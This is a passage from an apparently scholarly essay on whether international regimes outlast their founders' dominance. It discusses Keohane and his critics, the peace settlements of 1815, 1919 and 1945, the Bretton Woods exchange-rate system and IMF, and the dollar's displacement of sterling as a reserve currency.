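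The increasing returns that Ikenberry described also help an existing regime, much as wide acceptance helps an existing currency.

Krasner, who thought that regimes lag behind changes in power, explained the delay differently. He had already found in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* that earlier decisions had reshaped British and American society, and that both countries therefore failed to adjust their trade policies when their interests changed.

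The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the first years of a founder's decline, and Keohane himself expected the lag to be long. If regimes merely lag behind changes in power, the rules should eventually come to fit the new distribution, but if members have their own reasons to keep the rules, that may never happen. Several decades of compliance, and new agreements made under the old rules, would be evidence for Keohane's argument, though nobody has said how long a regime would have to last to rule out a lag.

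### Relative gains and domestic politics

The political scientist Joseph Grieco, a realist, objected that states care how their gains compare with those of others, because a partner that gains more now may become a more dangerous rival later. Suppose cooperation brings one government 3 and its partner 5, while without it each gets 2. A government that cares only about its own gain should cooperate. But if it also subtracts half of its partner's lead, cooperation is worth only 2 to it, the same as not cooperating.

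Keohane had conceded that governments may resist an agreement that benefits everyone if it benefits others more. He was writing chiefly about rich market economies, most of them American allies with little reason to fear one another. Grieco's objection is much stronger when the state gaining ground is a military rival. A regime could therefore survive its founder's decline relative to its allies and still fail when a rival catches up.

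Haggard and Simmons objected that scholars who used game theory treated each state as a single rational actor and neglected its domestic politics. In Keohane's model, a government knows its interests and calculates how best to serve them. The model does not account for elections that change how much a government values the regime.

### Whether American hegemony had declined at all

Keohane tested his argument on the 1970s and early 1980s, when American dominance had weakened and the world economy was in trouble. Even so, governments had not rushed to close their markets. The volume of the industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and grew faster than output in all the other years. When governments did protect their industries, they often persuaded exporters to limit sales "voluntarily", which avoided openly breaking GATT's rules. Keohane read this as a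 sign that the rules still mattered, although he acknowledged that the trade and monetary regimes had both become weaker.

Russett, in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?* (1985), doubted that the test had taken place. He distinguished a state's resources, or power base, from its control over outcomes, and argued that American control had not declined substantially, especially if one counted security as well as economics. Keohane had judged hegemony by raw materials, capital, markets and the production of highly valued goods, and Russett wanted to include military and scientific resources. He also thought that many of the post-war order's benefits had gone to the United States in particular, including influence from the spread of American culture.

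Susan Strange made a similar case in *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987), arguing that the United States still had the most power over the basic structures of security, production, finance and knowledge. If she and Russett were right, hegemonic stability theory would predict the survival of open trade in the 1970s, and that survival is not evidence of how regimes fare without a hegemon.

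Their objection is serious, but measuring hegemony by outcomes creates its own problem. If the survival of American-made rules counts as proof of American power, no regime can ever be shown to outlast its founder's dominance. Measuring resources instead avoids this circularity. The American share of world output had clearly fallen since 1945, but it was still far larger than any other country's. The 1970s therefore tested whether regimes could survive a smaller American lead, not the loss of that lead.

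Scholars still disagree about how far American hegemony ever existed. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) argues that, to the extent it existed, it lasted only briefly after the war, that the United States often threatened the order it claimed to uphold, and that the great powers now share the functions of a hegemon. On that view, regimes have operated without a hegemon for most of their history.

### How Keohane's view changed

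In *Hegemony and After* (2012), Keohane gave leadership more weight than the title of his 1984 book might suggest. He wrote that without leadership, states try to shift the burden of change onto one another, and that among democracies only the United States had the means and the unity to lead consistently. But he thought leaders do best by creating multilateral institutions, which spread the burden.

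In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) looked back after 31 years at the article that previewed the book. He wrote that its argument was that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules and would be less willing to invest in leadership, but that cooperation could still persist. Krasner (2016), in *The United States and China* in the same journal issue, still held that power was the most potent influence on regimes.

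Keohane later conceded a good part of Russett's and Strange's point. In *Discord in Global Politics*, a Harvard Political Review interview during the COVID-19 pandemic, he said he would retitle the book. He said American hegemony had revived after 1984 rather than declining continuously, partly because of the Soviet Union's collapse and partly because the American economy was unexpectedly dynamic. He thought his basic theory of why international institutions exist had held up best, along with his accounts of oil, trade and money in the 1970s and 1980s.

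Because of the revival, the regimes Keohane studied had a strong founder again for much of the period since 1984, so their survival is weaker evidence for his theory than it first appears. The revival doesn't refute the theory, which is about what states can do without a hegemon.

In the same interview, Keohane said that states support an organisation to the extent that they have influence in it, which complicates the original argument. He said the United States had become less committed to international institutions largely because it controlled them less. Rising states usually want more votes in return for staying. If Keohane is right, granting those votes may keep them in the regime but weaken the founder's support for it.

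## The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945

If binding institutions lock in an order, having more of them should make a settlement last longer. Ikenberry examines this claim in the peace settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and finds that the leading state proposed more far-reaching institutions each time. The first two settlements are weaker tests than they seem of whether a regime survives its founder's decline, because the rules of 1815 broke down while Britain was still near the height of its power, and the United States never joined the League of Nations it had proposed in 1919.

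### 1815: an agreement to consult

Britain ended the Napoleonic Wars with the strongest navy, the most money and most of the French and Dutch colonies. It gave many of the colonies back, returning Martinique, Guadeloupe and Réunion to France and Java to the Netherlands. It kept places that mattered to its sea routes, including Malta, Mauritius and the Cape of Good Hope. Returning colonies showed restraint, but it was a single concession and did not limit what Britain could do later.

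The settlement of 1815 arguably had two founders, because Russia had the strongest army on the continent and was a leading state alongside Britain. The historian Paul Schroeder, quoted in Classics of Strategy, calls the power relations of the time "hegemonic, not balanced", with Britain and Russia well above Austria, Prussia and France.

In November 1815 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia renewed their wartime league against France as the Quadruple Alliance. They also agreed to meet at fixed periods to discuss their common interests and ways to keep the peace. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, treats this consultation clause as one of the foundations of the Concert of Europe, the great powers' practice of managing European disputes together. The clause did not oblige them to agree or to act. An encyclopedia entry, *Concert of Europe*, calls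 it "little more than a pious exhortation".

At the first of these meetings, at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, the allies ended their occupation of France and admitted it to their circle. Russia proposed a stronger alliance there, which alarmed Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary. Britain argued in a memorandum at the meeting, quoted in *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005), that states could respond to a breach of the treaties but had no duty to. Tsar Alexander of Russia wanted a general guarantee, and Britain, the only one of the four allies with a strong parliament, resisted it. This counts against Ikenberry's view that the guarantee failed mainly because of the undemocratic states, above all Russia.

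The Concert had no staff, headquarters or voting rules. Rulers or foreign ministers attended its congresses, and ambassadors attended its more frequent conferences. Lascurettes lists 26 meetings, fewer than ten of them congresses. By convention, the powers avoided humiliating one another and usually deferred to whichever of them had the most at stake in a region.

Belgium shows how this worked. When the Belgians revolted against the Dutch king in 1830, France was tempted to expand into Belgium, while Prussia and Russia were inclined to help the king. The five powers met in London, renounced any territorial gains and agreed on an independent, neutral Belgium. The Dutch attacked in August 1831 and a French army drove them out. The other powers accepted this on condition that the French leave. France asked for a small piece of territory, but Britain opposed this, and the French soon left.

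Cooperation had already weakened by then. After revolutions in Spain and Naples in 1820, Austria, Russia and Prussia used a congress in Troppau to claim a general right to intervene against revolutionary governments. Castlereagh accepted that a power might intervene when a particular revolution threatened it, but rejected a general right to do so. He died in 1822, and his successor, George Canning, reportedly welcomed a return to "Every nation for itself and God for us all!" Leaders then largely stopped meeting in person, though their ambassadors still met.

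The revolutions of 1848 drove out Metternich, the Austrian minister who had done most to hold the eastern powers together. In 1854 Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea over the kind of Ottoman dispute that the Concert had managed before. Some scholars date the end of the Concert to the 1820s and others to 1914, while Lascurettes puts it between 1848 and 1856. The powers kept holding conferences long after that, but they no longer followed the Concert's central rule that they would settle territorial changes together.

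Lascurettes's reason, which runs against Ikenberry's view of democracies, is that after 1848 governments answered more to their publics and found it harder to justify cooperating with foreign regimes that voters disliked. *Pushing Restraint*, Roberts's (2001) review of *After Victory*, adds that European statesmen often complained that British parliamentary governments could not commit their successors. Public debate may well clarify a government's intentions but also make its promises easier to reverse.

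### Whether the Concert restrained anyone

Schroeder and Jervis think that it did. In *From Balance to Concert* (1985), Jervis argues that for some years after 1815 the powers did not exploit one another's temporary weaknesses, because each expected the same restraint from the others. He attributes this to the war, which had taught the victors how bad mutual hostility (mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma) could be and left them afraid that a quarrel would give France another chance. Jervis finds only two other concerts, in 1919–20 and 1945–46, both very short and both after wars against a would-be hegemon. He expects concerts to decay as memories of the war fade.

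In *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, Humphreys observes that Jervis takes his definition from the nineteenth-century case, which seems to rule out a concert that forms without a great war. Jervis's explanation also gives the consultation clause a secondary role. Jennifer Mitzen gives the meetings a larger role in *Power in Concert*, arguing that states that have justified themselves in a shared forum feel less free to depart from what they said there.

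Slantchev accepts that the powers behaved differently after 1815 but attributes this to the territorial settlement they made at Vienna. The strongest states were satisfied with it, and almost any attempt to change it would have hurt some group of states strong enough to resist. These states had their own reasons to enforce the settlement and did not need a general duty to do so.

A crisis over Syria supports this. France backed Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, against the Ottoman sultan, and in 1840 the other four powers agreed on terms without France. France mobilised nearly half a million soldiers, then backed down when it became clear that the others would not. It seems to have done so because it feared having to fight all four, rather than because of anything said at a conference.

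Slantchev's best evidence is the dispute over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, which arose in 1848 and again in 1864. In 1848 Prussia supported a revolt there against Danish rule. Russia, with British and French backing, warned Prussia off, and Prussia sought an armistice. In 1864 Prussia and Austria drove the Danes out of Schleswig, and Russia did not stop them. The powers held a conference in London that year, but it failed. The cases are not identical, since Bismarck ran Prussian policy by 1864, but they suggest that conferences worked best when a strong state was ready to enforce the result.

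The Crimean War weakened Russia, which had lost, needed time for reforms at home, and was barred by the peace terms from keeping a navy in the Black Sea. The war also turned Russia against the settlement and made it willing to help France overturn it. In Slantchev's view, the system had always "needed Russia more than she needed it". The Concert's rules thus failed after one of its two main supporters withdrew, while the other was still rich and strong.

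But threats do not explain everything. Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, agrees with the sceptics that the balance of power restrained states, but finds that Russia, Prussia and France also restrained themselves. In late 1814 Russia and Prussia were in dispute with Austria, Britain and France over Poland and Saxony. British troops were still fighting the United States and Austria's finances were in ruins, so Russia had a reasonable chance of winning a war for supremacy in Europe, yet it compromised. Rendall attributes the compromise to cautious leaders and moderate regimes. The consultation clause cannot have caused it, because the powers settled this crisis months before they signed the clause.

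Slantchev's account of the Greek revolt of the 1820s supports the same conclusion. He sees no chance that the other powers would have combined against Russia, yet Alexander held back from attacking the Ottoman Empire because he valued the European settlement. The Concert's meetings probably helped states that already wanted peace to agree on terms, but there is much less evidence that they restrained any state that wanted something else.

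### 1919: a League without its sponsor

President Woodrow Wilson blamed the balance of power for the First World War and wanted the League of Nations to replace it. Under Article 10 of its Covenant, members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against outside attack. Article 16 provided for economic sanctions against a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. A Council led by the great powers would normally decide unanimously. By joining, the United States would have accepted a standing commitment to defend other members and a forum where they could question how it used its power.

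France wanted a firmer commitment, so it dropped its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for treaties in which the United States and Britain promised to help it against an unprovoked German attack. Both promises lapsed because the Senate never voted on the American treaty and the British promise depended on American ratification. France had made the kind of bargain Ikenberry describes, and by then it had already made its concession.

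The Senate's dispute over the League was largely about Article 10. Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Republican majority, wanted a reservation under which the United States would have no obligation to defend another country unless Congress approved it in each case. Wilson thought this would nullify the Covenant and asked Democrats to vote against it. Ratification needed the support of two thirds of the senators voting.

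| Senate vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919, with reservations | 39 | 55 |
| 19 November 1919, without reservations | 38 | 53 |
| 19 March 1920, with reservations | 49 | 35 |

In March the treaty fell seven votes short. Most senators had by then voted for the League in one form or another, which supports Ikenberry's view that an agreement was within reach. But the version that came closest to passing would have left Congress free to decide every case. A less stubborn president could probably have brought the United States into the League, but not under the binding commitment Wilson had designed.

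The League began work in 1920 with Britain and France as its leading members. It settled a dispute between Sweden and Finland over the Åland Islands in 1921 and stopped fighting between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925. It did not stop great powers from seizing territory. Japan took Manchuria in 1931 and left the League after the Assembly condemned its actions in 1933. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about fifty members imposed sanctions, but they left out oil, partly because the United States was not obliged to join and could have supplied it instead. They lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had conquered the country.

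American absence made enforcement harder but doesn't explain the whole failure. Britain and France could have closed the Suez Canal to Italian troopships but didn't, because they wanted to avoid a war and keep Italy on their side against Germany. Keohane's small group of states needs members who share a goal and want it enough to make sacrifices for it, and Britain and France did not want it enough.

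The League of Nations lasted for ten years after its security rules had lost all serious credibility. Its Assembly met for the last time in April 1946 and voted to dissolve the League and transfer its assets to the United Nations. Some of its work continued, and the International Labour Organization, which the same peace settlement created, still exists. The United States joined the ILO in 1934.

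The League's history shows what can happen to a regime whose most powerful sponsor stays out. American power grew between the wars, so the case doesn't test what happens when a founder declines.

### 1945: the most binding settlement

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the IMF and the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a set of alliances in Asia. According to Lascurettes, President Roosevelt used the Concert of Europe as a guide for the United Nations Security Council. Each permanent member can veto a decision, so the Council cannot act against the United States without American consent. Other institutions, especially the alliances, committed the United States more than the Council did.

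Ikenberry ranks the 1945 settlement as the most binding because it best met the conditions of his theory. The United States was further ahead of other states than Britain had been in 1815 or than it had been itself in 1919, and its main partners were also democracies. Roberts objects that the phrase "leading state" hides large differences. American forces demobilised very quickly in 1919, and in 1945 the United States could not counter the Red Army in Eastern Europe. The order Ikenberry describes covered only the part of the world outside Soviet control.

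| | 1815 | 1919 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's power | Britain first in wealth and at sea, Russia on land | United States the largest economy, but its army soon disbanded | United States with about two fifths of world output or more |
| Leader's form of government | Parliamentary monarchy with few voters in Britain, autocracy in Russia | Democracy | Democracy |
| Limits it accepted | Consultation, no territorial change without the other powers | None, after the Senate's votes | Shared decisions in many bodies, standing alliances |
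| Common threat | France and revolution | A disarmed Germany, feared mainly by France | The Soviet Union, from about 1947 |
| How long the rules lasted | Strong until 1822, weaker until 1853 | Security rules until about 1936 | Fixed exchange rates until the early 1970s, many others still in force |

The ranking only partly fits Ikenberry's prediction. The settlement with the most binding institutions has lasted longest, but the loose agreement of 1815 kept the great powers at peace longer than the League's much more detailed Covenant did.

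### The Soviet threat as a rival explanation

Many realists would say that a common enemy held the order of 1945 together. Ikenberry acknowledges that the Cold War reinforced cooperation and makes the effect of the institutions hard to judge. Comparing the three settlements cannot show which explanation is right, because the 1945 settlement combined the widest gap in power, the most democratic partners and the most lasting threat. Fear of an enemy also fits the earlier cases reasonably well. Fear of France helped hold the Quadruple Alliance together, but by 1854 Britain was fighting on France's side. After 1919 the victors disagreed about how dangerous Germany still was.

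The Soviet threat explains the postwar alliances better than it explains the economic institutions. Governments agreed on the IMF in July 1944 and on the United Nations Charter in June 1945, when the Soviet Union was still an ally, so the threat cannot have been the reason for them. NATO came in 1949 and the security treaty with Japan in 1951, after relations had broken down. The threat was also not enough to make the United States accept every limit, since Washington gave up on the charter of the International Trade Organization in 1950, during the Korean War. That failure is a problem for Ikenberry's argument too, because American power and democratic partners were not enough to get the charter accepted either.

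If open politics made the allies' commitments credible, those commitments should have bound dictatorships less firmly. But Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO, and it stayed in the alliance under the same regime for the next 25 years. This supports the view that a shared threat held the alliance together, though one small member is weak evidence.

The end of the Cold War offers a better test, because the threat disappeared while the institutions remained. Ikenberry argues that the institutions even helped to end the Cold War. In his account, Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit their weakness. Records of what those leaders said to one another could support this if they showed that the institutions reassured them, and not only that a bankrupt government accepted terms it could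 no longer refuse.

NATO's survival after 1991 counts against the simplest version of the threat explanation, but realists have others, and Ikenberry discusses two. William Wohlforth argued that the United States was so far ahead that opposing it would have been useless. Michael Mastanduno argued that it used its resources to reassure its allies and win them over. If Wohlforth is right, allies should start to pull away as the American lead shrinks. If Mastanduno is right, they should do so when Washington stops reassuring them, even if its lead is intact. If the institutions themselves bind the allies, they should go on using them for some time in either case, and should make significant sacrifices to keep them.

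## The Bretton Woods exchange rate system and the Fund that survived it

In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, the clearest case in the 1945 settlement of the founder breaking its own rule.

### Keynes's clearing union and White's fund

American and British officials planned the Bretton Woods system during the Second World War. Both sides wanted to avoid repeating the 1930s, when governments had devalued their currencies to gain exports and rationed foreign currency. But the United States expected to be a creditor after the war and Britain expected to be a debtor, so they disagreed about whether creditors or debtors should have to correct imbalances in payments between countries.

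John Maynard Keynes, who led the British planners, proposed an International Clearing Union, a central bank for central banks. It would issue a new currency called bancor, fixed in value to gold. A country that paid out more abroad than it took in could overdraw its account up to a limit, and countries in surplus would receive the bancor. Debtors would face stiffer penalties as they neared the limit, but creditors would also have to act, for example by cutting tariffs or letting their currencies rise. The plan set no limit on how much bancor a creditor had to accept. Bordo (1993), in *The Bretton Woods International Monetary System*, puts the credit available at $25–30 billion, of which the United States might have had to absorb up to $26 billion.

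Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury proposed a much smaller fund of $5 billion. Each member would pay in a quota of gold and its own currency, and a member in deficit would use its own currency to buy the currency it needed. The United States could therefore lose no more than it had paid in. White's plan put less pressure on creditors than Keynes's.

The compromise followed White's plan more closely than Keynes's. Britain gave up the clearing union, bancor and the overdrafts, and settled for a fund of $8.8 billion. In return, governments kept the right to control capital movements, and the Fund lost the power to intervene in their domestic policies. Britain also got some of the financial help it wanted through a separate American loan of $3.75 billion in December 1945.

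The scarce-currency clause addressed Britain's fear of another American slump. If the United States imported too little, other countries would run short of dollars and the Fund might run out too. The Fund could then declare the dollar scarce, which would allow members to ration their purchases from the United States. On paper this was a considerable concession by the leading state, because it let others discriminate against American exports, but the Fund never used the clause.

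American power explains much of this outcome, though perhaps not all of it. In *Why White, Not Keynes?*, Boughton (2002) also attributes it to differences between the two men's ideas, and finds White the more multilateral. Congress mattered too, because White doubted that it would ratify a system built on a new international currency. He was probably right, according to a book review published by the IMF.

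### How the par value system worked

Each member declared a par value, an official exchange rate in gold or dollars, and kept its currency within 1% of it. A member could change its par value to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that the Articles of Agreement (the Fund's founding treaty) never defined. The Fund would not object to changes of up to 10% in total, but larger ones needed its approval.

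The Articles treated all currencies as equals, but in practice only the United States tied its currency directly to gold, at $35 an ounce, and other countries held their rates by buying and selling dollars. A country that ran short of dollars had to borrow, devalue or slow its economy. The United States could pay in its own currency, so it came under pressure only when foreign governments asked for gold.

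The rules bound the larger members only loosely, even at the height of American dominance. France set up several exchange rates at once in 1948, Britain gave the Fund 24 hours' notice of a large devaluation in 1949, and Canada let its currency float from 1950 to 1961. The Fund's main sanction was refusing to lend. Bordo (2017), in *The Operation and Demise of the Bretton Woods System; 1958 to 1971*, notes that the Fund refused to lend to France until 1952, with little effect because France was receiving Marshall Plan aid from the United States.

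### The Triffin dilemma

The system worked as intended only from the end of 1958, when the main Western European countries made their currencies convertible for trade. By then the economist Robert Triffin had identified a weakness in it, which he described in *Gold and the Dollar Crisis* (1960).

As world trade grew, central banks needed larger reserves to defend their exchange rates. Gold mines could not supply enough at $35 an ounce, so central banks accumulated dollars as well. Those dollars came from deficits in the American balance of payments. The United States usually exported more than it imported, but it spent more than that surplus on foreign investment, military bases and aid.

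Every dollar a foreign central bank held was a potential claim on American gold. In 1960, foreign claims were about equal to the US gold stock. If the claims had then grown by 5% a year and the United States had lost no gold, its gold would have covered only 63% of them by 1970. Once claims exceed the gold, each central bank has a reason to convert its dollars before the others do, like depositors in a bank run. But if the United States ended its deficits to prevent a run, other countries would be short of reserves, and Triffin feared a worldwide deflation like that of the 1930s.

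The gold figures below come from Bordo's *U.S. monetary gold stock*. Truman's *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System* (2017) gives the claims for 1960 and their growth over the previous two years.

| End of year | US gold stock, $ billion | Foreign dollar claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 22.8 | Well below the gold stock |
| 1958 | 20.6 | About $11.9 billion, official and private |
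| 1960 | 17.8 | $17.4 billion, official and private |
| 1964 | 15.5 | Official claims alone above the gold stock |
| 1970 | 11.1 | Official claims alone well above the gold stock |

Only official holders could exchange dollars for gold at the US Treasury. But private holders could add to the demand for that gold by selling dollars to their own central banks, which could then exchange them.

The table fits Triffin's argument, but a shortage of gold need not bring a system down. Bordo and McCauley, in *Triffin*, find that the American gold position after the war was no worse than Britain's in 1900, and it took the First World War to break sterling's link to gold. They think better American policies were feasible and could have kept Bretton Woods going. Other economists argued in the 1960s that the United States was acting as the world's bank, making long-term loans and taking short-term deposits,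 which a bank can do indefinitely if its depositors trust it.

Triffin also wrongly expected the system to fail through deflation. It broke down during an inflation that began in the United States around 1965. Meltzer (1991), in *U.S. Policy in the Bretton Woods Era*, observes that the drafters thought American inflation unlikely or had not considered it. They wrote a clause against an American slump but no equivalent rule against American inflation.

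### From the Gold Pool to floating rates

In October 1960 the price of gold in London rose above $40 an ounce, partly because traders expected John F. Kennedy to pursue inflationary policies if elected president. Eight central banks responded by forming the Gold Pool, which sold gold in London to keep the price near $35. The United States officially supplied about half of the gold. Truman points out that it actually supplied close to all of it, because the other members largely replaced what they sold by buying more from the US Treasury.

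The United States also taxed some foreign investment and arranged to borrow foreign currencies from other central banks. In 1969 the IMF's members agreed to create special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the Fund allocates to its members. These resembled the remedy Triffin had proposed but came too late to relieve the pressure on the dollar. Bordo and Humpage (2014), in *Federal Reserve Policy and Bretton Woods*, argue that some of the Treasury's stopgaps made inflation more likely by leaving the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, free to concentrate on domestic aims.

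The Gold Pool failed after Britain devalued the pound in November 1967. Speculators expected the dollar to be next and bought gold, and the Pool lost $3 billion between December and March. The American share of the loss was $2.2 billion. The members closed the Pool on 17 March 1968. They agreed to keep trading gold with one another at $35 an ounce but to stay out of the private market, where the price could now rise.

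The United States still promised to convert official dollars into gold, but it pressed its allies hard not to ask. It had already threatened to withdraw troops from West Germany, which depended on them and refrained from converting its dollars. France, less willing to defer to Washington, had converted dollars into gold between 1965 and 1968. Bordo, Simard and White, in *France and the Bretton Woods International Monetary System 1960 to 1968*, interpret this as a tactic to make the United States negotiate a reform. The gold promise gave weaker states leverage over the regime's founder, but some of them depended on its military protection, which made using that leverage risky.

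The final crisis came in 1971. Dollars poured into West Germany, which let the mark float in May. In early August the United States learned that France and Britain meant to convert dollars into gold. On 15 August President Nixon closed the "gold window", through which the Treasury exchanged gold for dollars held by foreign governments and central banks. He also froze wages and prices for 90 days and put a 10% surcharge on imports. The surcharge was meant chiefly to make other countries raise the value of their currencies. Nixon called the suspension of gold payments temporary, and Truman says that Nixon's officials did not intend to end the exchange rate system.

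The surcharge helped the United States get much of what it wanted. In the Smithsonian agreement of 18 December 1971, ten leading industrial countries set new exchange rates that devalued the dollar, and allowed wider margins around those rates. The official price of gold rose to $38 an ounce, but the United States did not resume selling it. The agreement, which Nixon called the most significant monetary agreement in history, lasted about fifteen months, until renewed speculation forced the main currencies to float in March 1973.

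A committee representing twenty IMF constituencies tried to design a new system of par values and failed. For the next five years, most of the leading members were in breach of the Articles, yet they stayed in the Fund and rewrote the rules to fit what they were doing. The amended Articles took effect on 1 April 1978. They let each member choose almost any exchange rate arrangement except a link to gold. A return to par values required 85% of the votes, which gave the United States a veto.

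### Decline, design or choice

American decline explains why the gold promise became harder to keep. The United States held between two thirds and three quarters of the world's monetary gold when the system began, but less than half by 1960. Decline explains the outcome of the crisis much less well. The United States imposed an import surcharge and got the devaluation it wanted four months later, which a state that could no longer make the rules would have struggled to do.

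The design was flawed. Apart from the problem of gold, it encouraged governments to put off a change in the exchange rate until everyone could see it coming. Speculators could then sell a weak currency with almost no risk, since its value might fall but was very unlikely to rise. This weakness mattered more as it became easier to move money across borders. By 1971, Truman writes, a foreign central bank might have to buy billions of dollars in a day to defend its exchange rate.

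Joanne Gowa put more weight on American priorities. In *Closing the Gold Window* (1983), she argued that Nixon administration officials broadly agreed on putting the freedom to run the American economy ahead of the monetary system. Meltzer finds that domestic aims had come first since the Kennedy administration. He lists four remedies for the deficit in the early 1960s: devaluing, deflating, borrowing from foreigners and imposing controls. Kennedy had ruled out the first two by promising to keep gold at $35 and to speed up growth.

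Truman says that the United States "was not forced" to close the gold window on 15 August. It still had $10.2 billion in gold at the end of the year. It could have raised interest rates and accepted a recession, or negotiated a higher gold price without first suspending its promise to convert dollars into gold. But Nixon wanted a growing economy before the 1972 election. In Keohane's terms, the United States now expected to do better without the promise than with it.

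Gowa's explanation is therefore the strongest for August 1971, but it works less well for March 1973. The Smithsonian agreement kept fixed rates without the promise of gold, and they still collapsed. This was not a clean test of the design, because American policy remained inflationary, but it suggests that a president more willing to defend the dollar would only have delayed the end of fixed rates. The United States chose when to break its promise, and capital movements made the old arrangement very hard to restore.

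The promise to convert dollars into gold did have some effect on American policy. For a decade, American governments taxed foreign investment, borrowed abroad and argued with their allies to avoid breaking it, but they would not accept a recession to keep it. This supports Schweller's doubt that an institution can hold the strongest state to a rule when following it would do that state serious harm.

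### Whether the purpose held

John Ruggie argued in 1982 that the end of fixed rates had changed the regime's instruments but left its purpose, embedded liberalism, largely intact. There is a good economic reason to think floating rates served that purpose. A country can't have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy all at once. The designers of 1944 had given up the free movement of capital. When capital controls began to fail, governments had to give up either fixed rates or control of their own interest rates, and most large economies gave up fixed rates. They also avoided a return to the exchange controls and trade blocs of the 1930s.

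But the original Articles listed stable exchange rates among the Fund's purposes, and governments did not keep rates stable. In Bordo's 1993 study, the exchange rates of the seven largest industrial economies changed by an average of 0.8% a year in 1959–70 and 8.9% a year in 1974–89. Ruggie can call fixed rates an instrument only by defining the purpose broadly, which Haggard and Simmons warned about.

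A narrower norm gives a fairer test of whether the regime survived. According to Truman, one novelty of Bretton Woods was that exchange rates became a concern of all members. The Articles of 1978 kept this norm by forbidding members to manipulate their exchange rates for unfair advantage and requiring them to discuss their policies with the Fund. States can break both obligations, so the survival of these rules is some evidence that the regime lasted, though they constrain governments much less than par values did.

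### New work for the Fund

The amended Articles gave the Fund the task of surveillance. Its economists visit most members about once a year, examine their budgets, interest rates and exchange rate policies, and report to the executive board. The Fund can criticise a rich country that doesn't need a loan, but it has little power to make that country change its policies.

The Fund has much more influence over borrowers, and its lending was growing well before the par value system ended. Truman reports that the Fund paid out about $1.2 billion in total in its financial years 1948 to 1956, but an average of $1.4 billion a year over the next fifteen years. When that system ended, the Fund already had money, staff and long experience of attaching conditions to loans.

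The borrowers then changed. After oil prices rose in 1973–74, the Fund set up a special facility to help members pay for imports, and it began to offer longer loans to countries whose problems would take years to correct. Britain and Italy still borrowed in the 1970s, but for most of the next three decades nearly all the borrowers were developing countries or, from about 1990, former communist states.

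Mexico's debt crisis gave the Fund a larger role. In August 1982, Mexico announced that it couldn't meet its payments to foreign banks. Each bank wanted to get its own money out while the others kept lending, but if they had all pulled out, they would all have been worse off. The Fund's managing director, Jacques de Larosière, refused to approve a loan until the banks had promised $5 billion of their own. The Fund was solving a problem of cooperation among private lenders, a task it wasn't given in 1944.

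The Fund thus outlived its central rule, but only part of its function survived. Members can still get emergency finance on conditions, though the borrowers are now mostly different countries than before. They no longer get steady exchange rates. Governments adapted the Fund instead of replacing it, as we would expect from Keohane's argument about the difficulty of building a new regime.

The United States also had its own reasons to keep the Fund. American banks had lent heavily in Latin America, and the Fund's programmes made repayment more likely. The Reagan administration came to office sceptical of the Fund, but after the Mexican crisis it asked Congress to give the Fund more money, and Congress approved $8.4 billion in November 1983.

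## Sterling's decline and the dollar's persistence

After August 1971, foreign central banks could no longer exchange their dollars for American gold, but they kept holding dollars as a reserve currency, one they could use to pay for imports, repay foreign debts or support their own exchange rates. No treaty required them to choose the dollar after the Bretton Woods exchange rates ended, so its survival as a reserve currency depends largely on what its users gain from it. Sterling had been a reserve currency earlier, and Britain, unlike the United States, clearly lost its economic lead while other countries were still using its currency.

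### Why users stay with a currency

A Korean firm that sells to Brazil may well ask for dollars because its own suppliers and banks use them. A government borrowing abroad finds the most lenders for dollar debt, and its central bank then needs dollars in case borrowers and importers run short. Each of these decisions makes the dollar a little more useful to everyone else, which is a network effect. Heavy use also makes a currency cheap to trade because buyers and sellers are easy to find.

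Suppose 100 users choose between currencies A and B. On their own merits, A is worth 2 to each user and B is worth 4, perhaps because B's issuer has lower inflation. Each user also gains 0.1 for every user of the same currency, itself included. At the start everyone uses A and gets 12. A user that switched to B while the rest stayed with A would get 4.1, so nobody switches, although each would get 14 if everyone used B.

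| Users of B | Gain from using B | Gain from using A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 11.9 |
| 20 | 6 | 10 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 14 | – |

The turning point is 40. If 30 users move together, they would do better to go back, but if 50 move, the other 50 have reason to follow. In general, the share of users that has to move is

½ × (1 − d/w)

where d is B's advantage on its merits (here 2) and w is what a user gains from the network when everyone belongs to it (here 10). If w fell to 4, a quarter of the users would be enough. If it fell below 2, they would move one at a time.

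Two currencies can still coexist despite network effects. Suppose 30 of the users trade mainly with B's home country and gain an extra 6 from using B. Once they have moved to B together, they get 13 from it and would get about 9 from A. The other 70 get 9 from A and would get about 7 from B. Neither group has a reason to switch, so the split can last.

### How the dollar overtook sterling

American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s, according to Angus Maddison's estimates, but sterling was still the leading reserve currency forty years later. *The rise and fall of the dollar* (Eichengreen and Flandreau, 2009) cites Peter Lindert's estimates that London held 64% of known official foreign exchange in 1899 and 48% in 1913. Over the same period, Paris's share rose from 15% to 31%, largely because Russia borrowed in France and kept money there. Hardly any government held reserves in New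 York.

Much of the dollar's long delay in overtaking sterling may have come from weak American financial institutions rather than from sterling's network, which would make the delay weaker evidence of lock-in than it looks. The United States had no working central bank until 1914, so a foreign bank with dollar assets couldn't be sure of selling them quickly in a panic. Flandreau and Eichengreen (2010), in *The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England*, find that the dollar overtook sterling in trade credit during the First World War and just after it. The new Federal Reserve helped by acting as a market maker, standing ready to trade in the bills that financed commerce.

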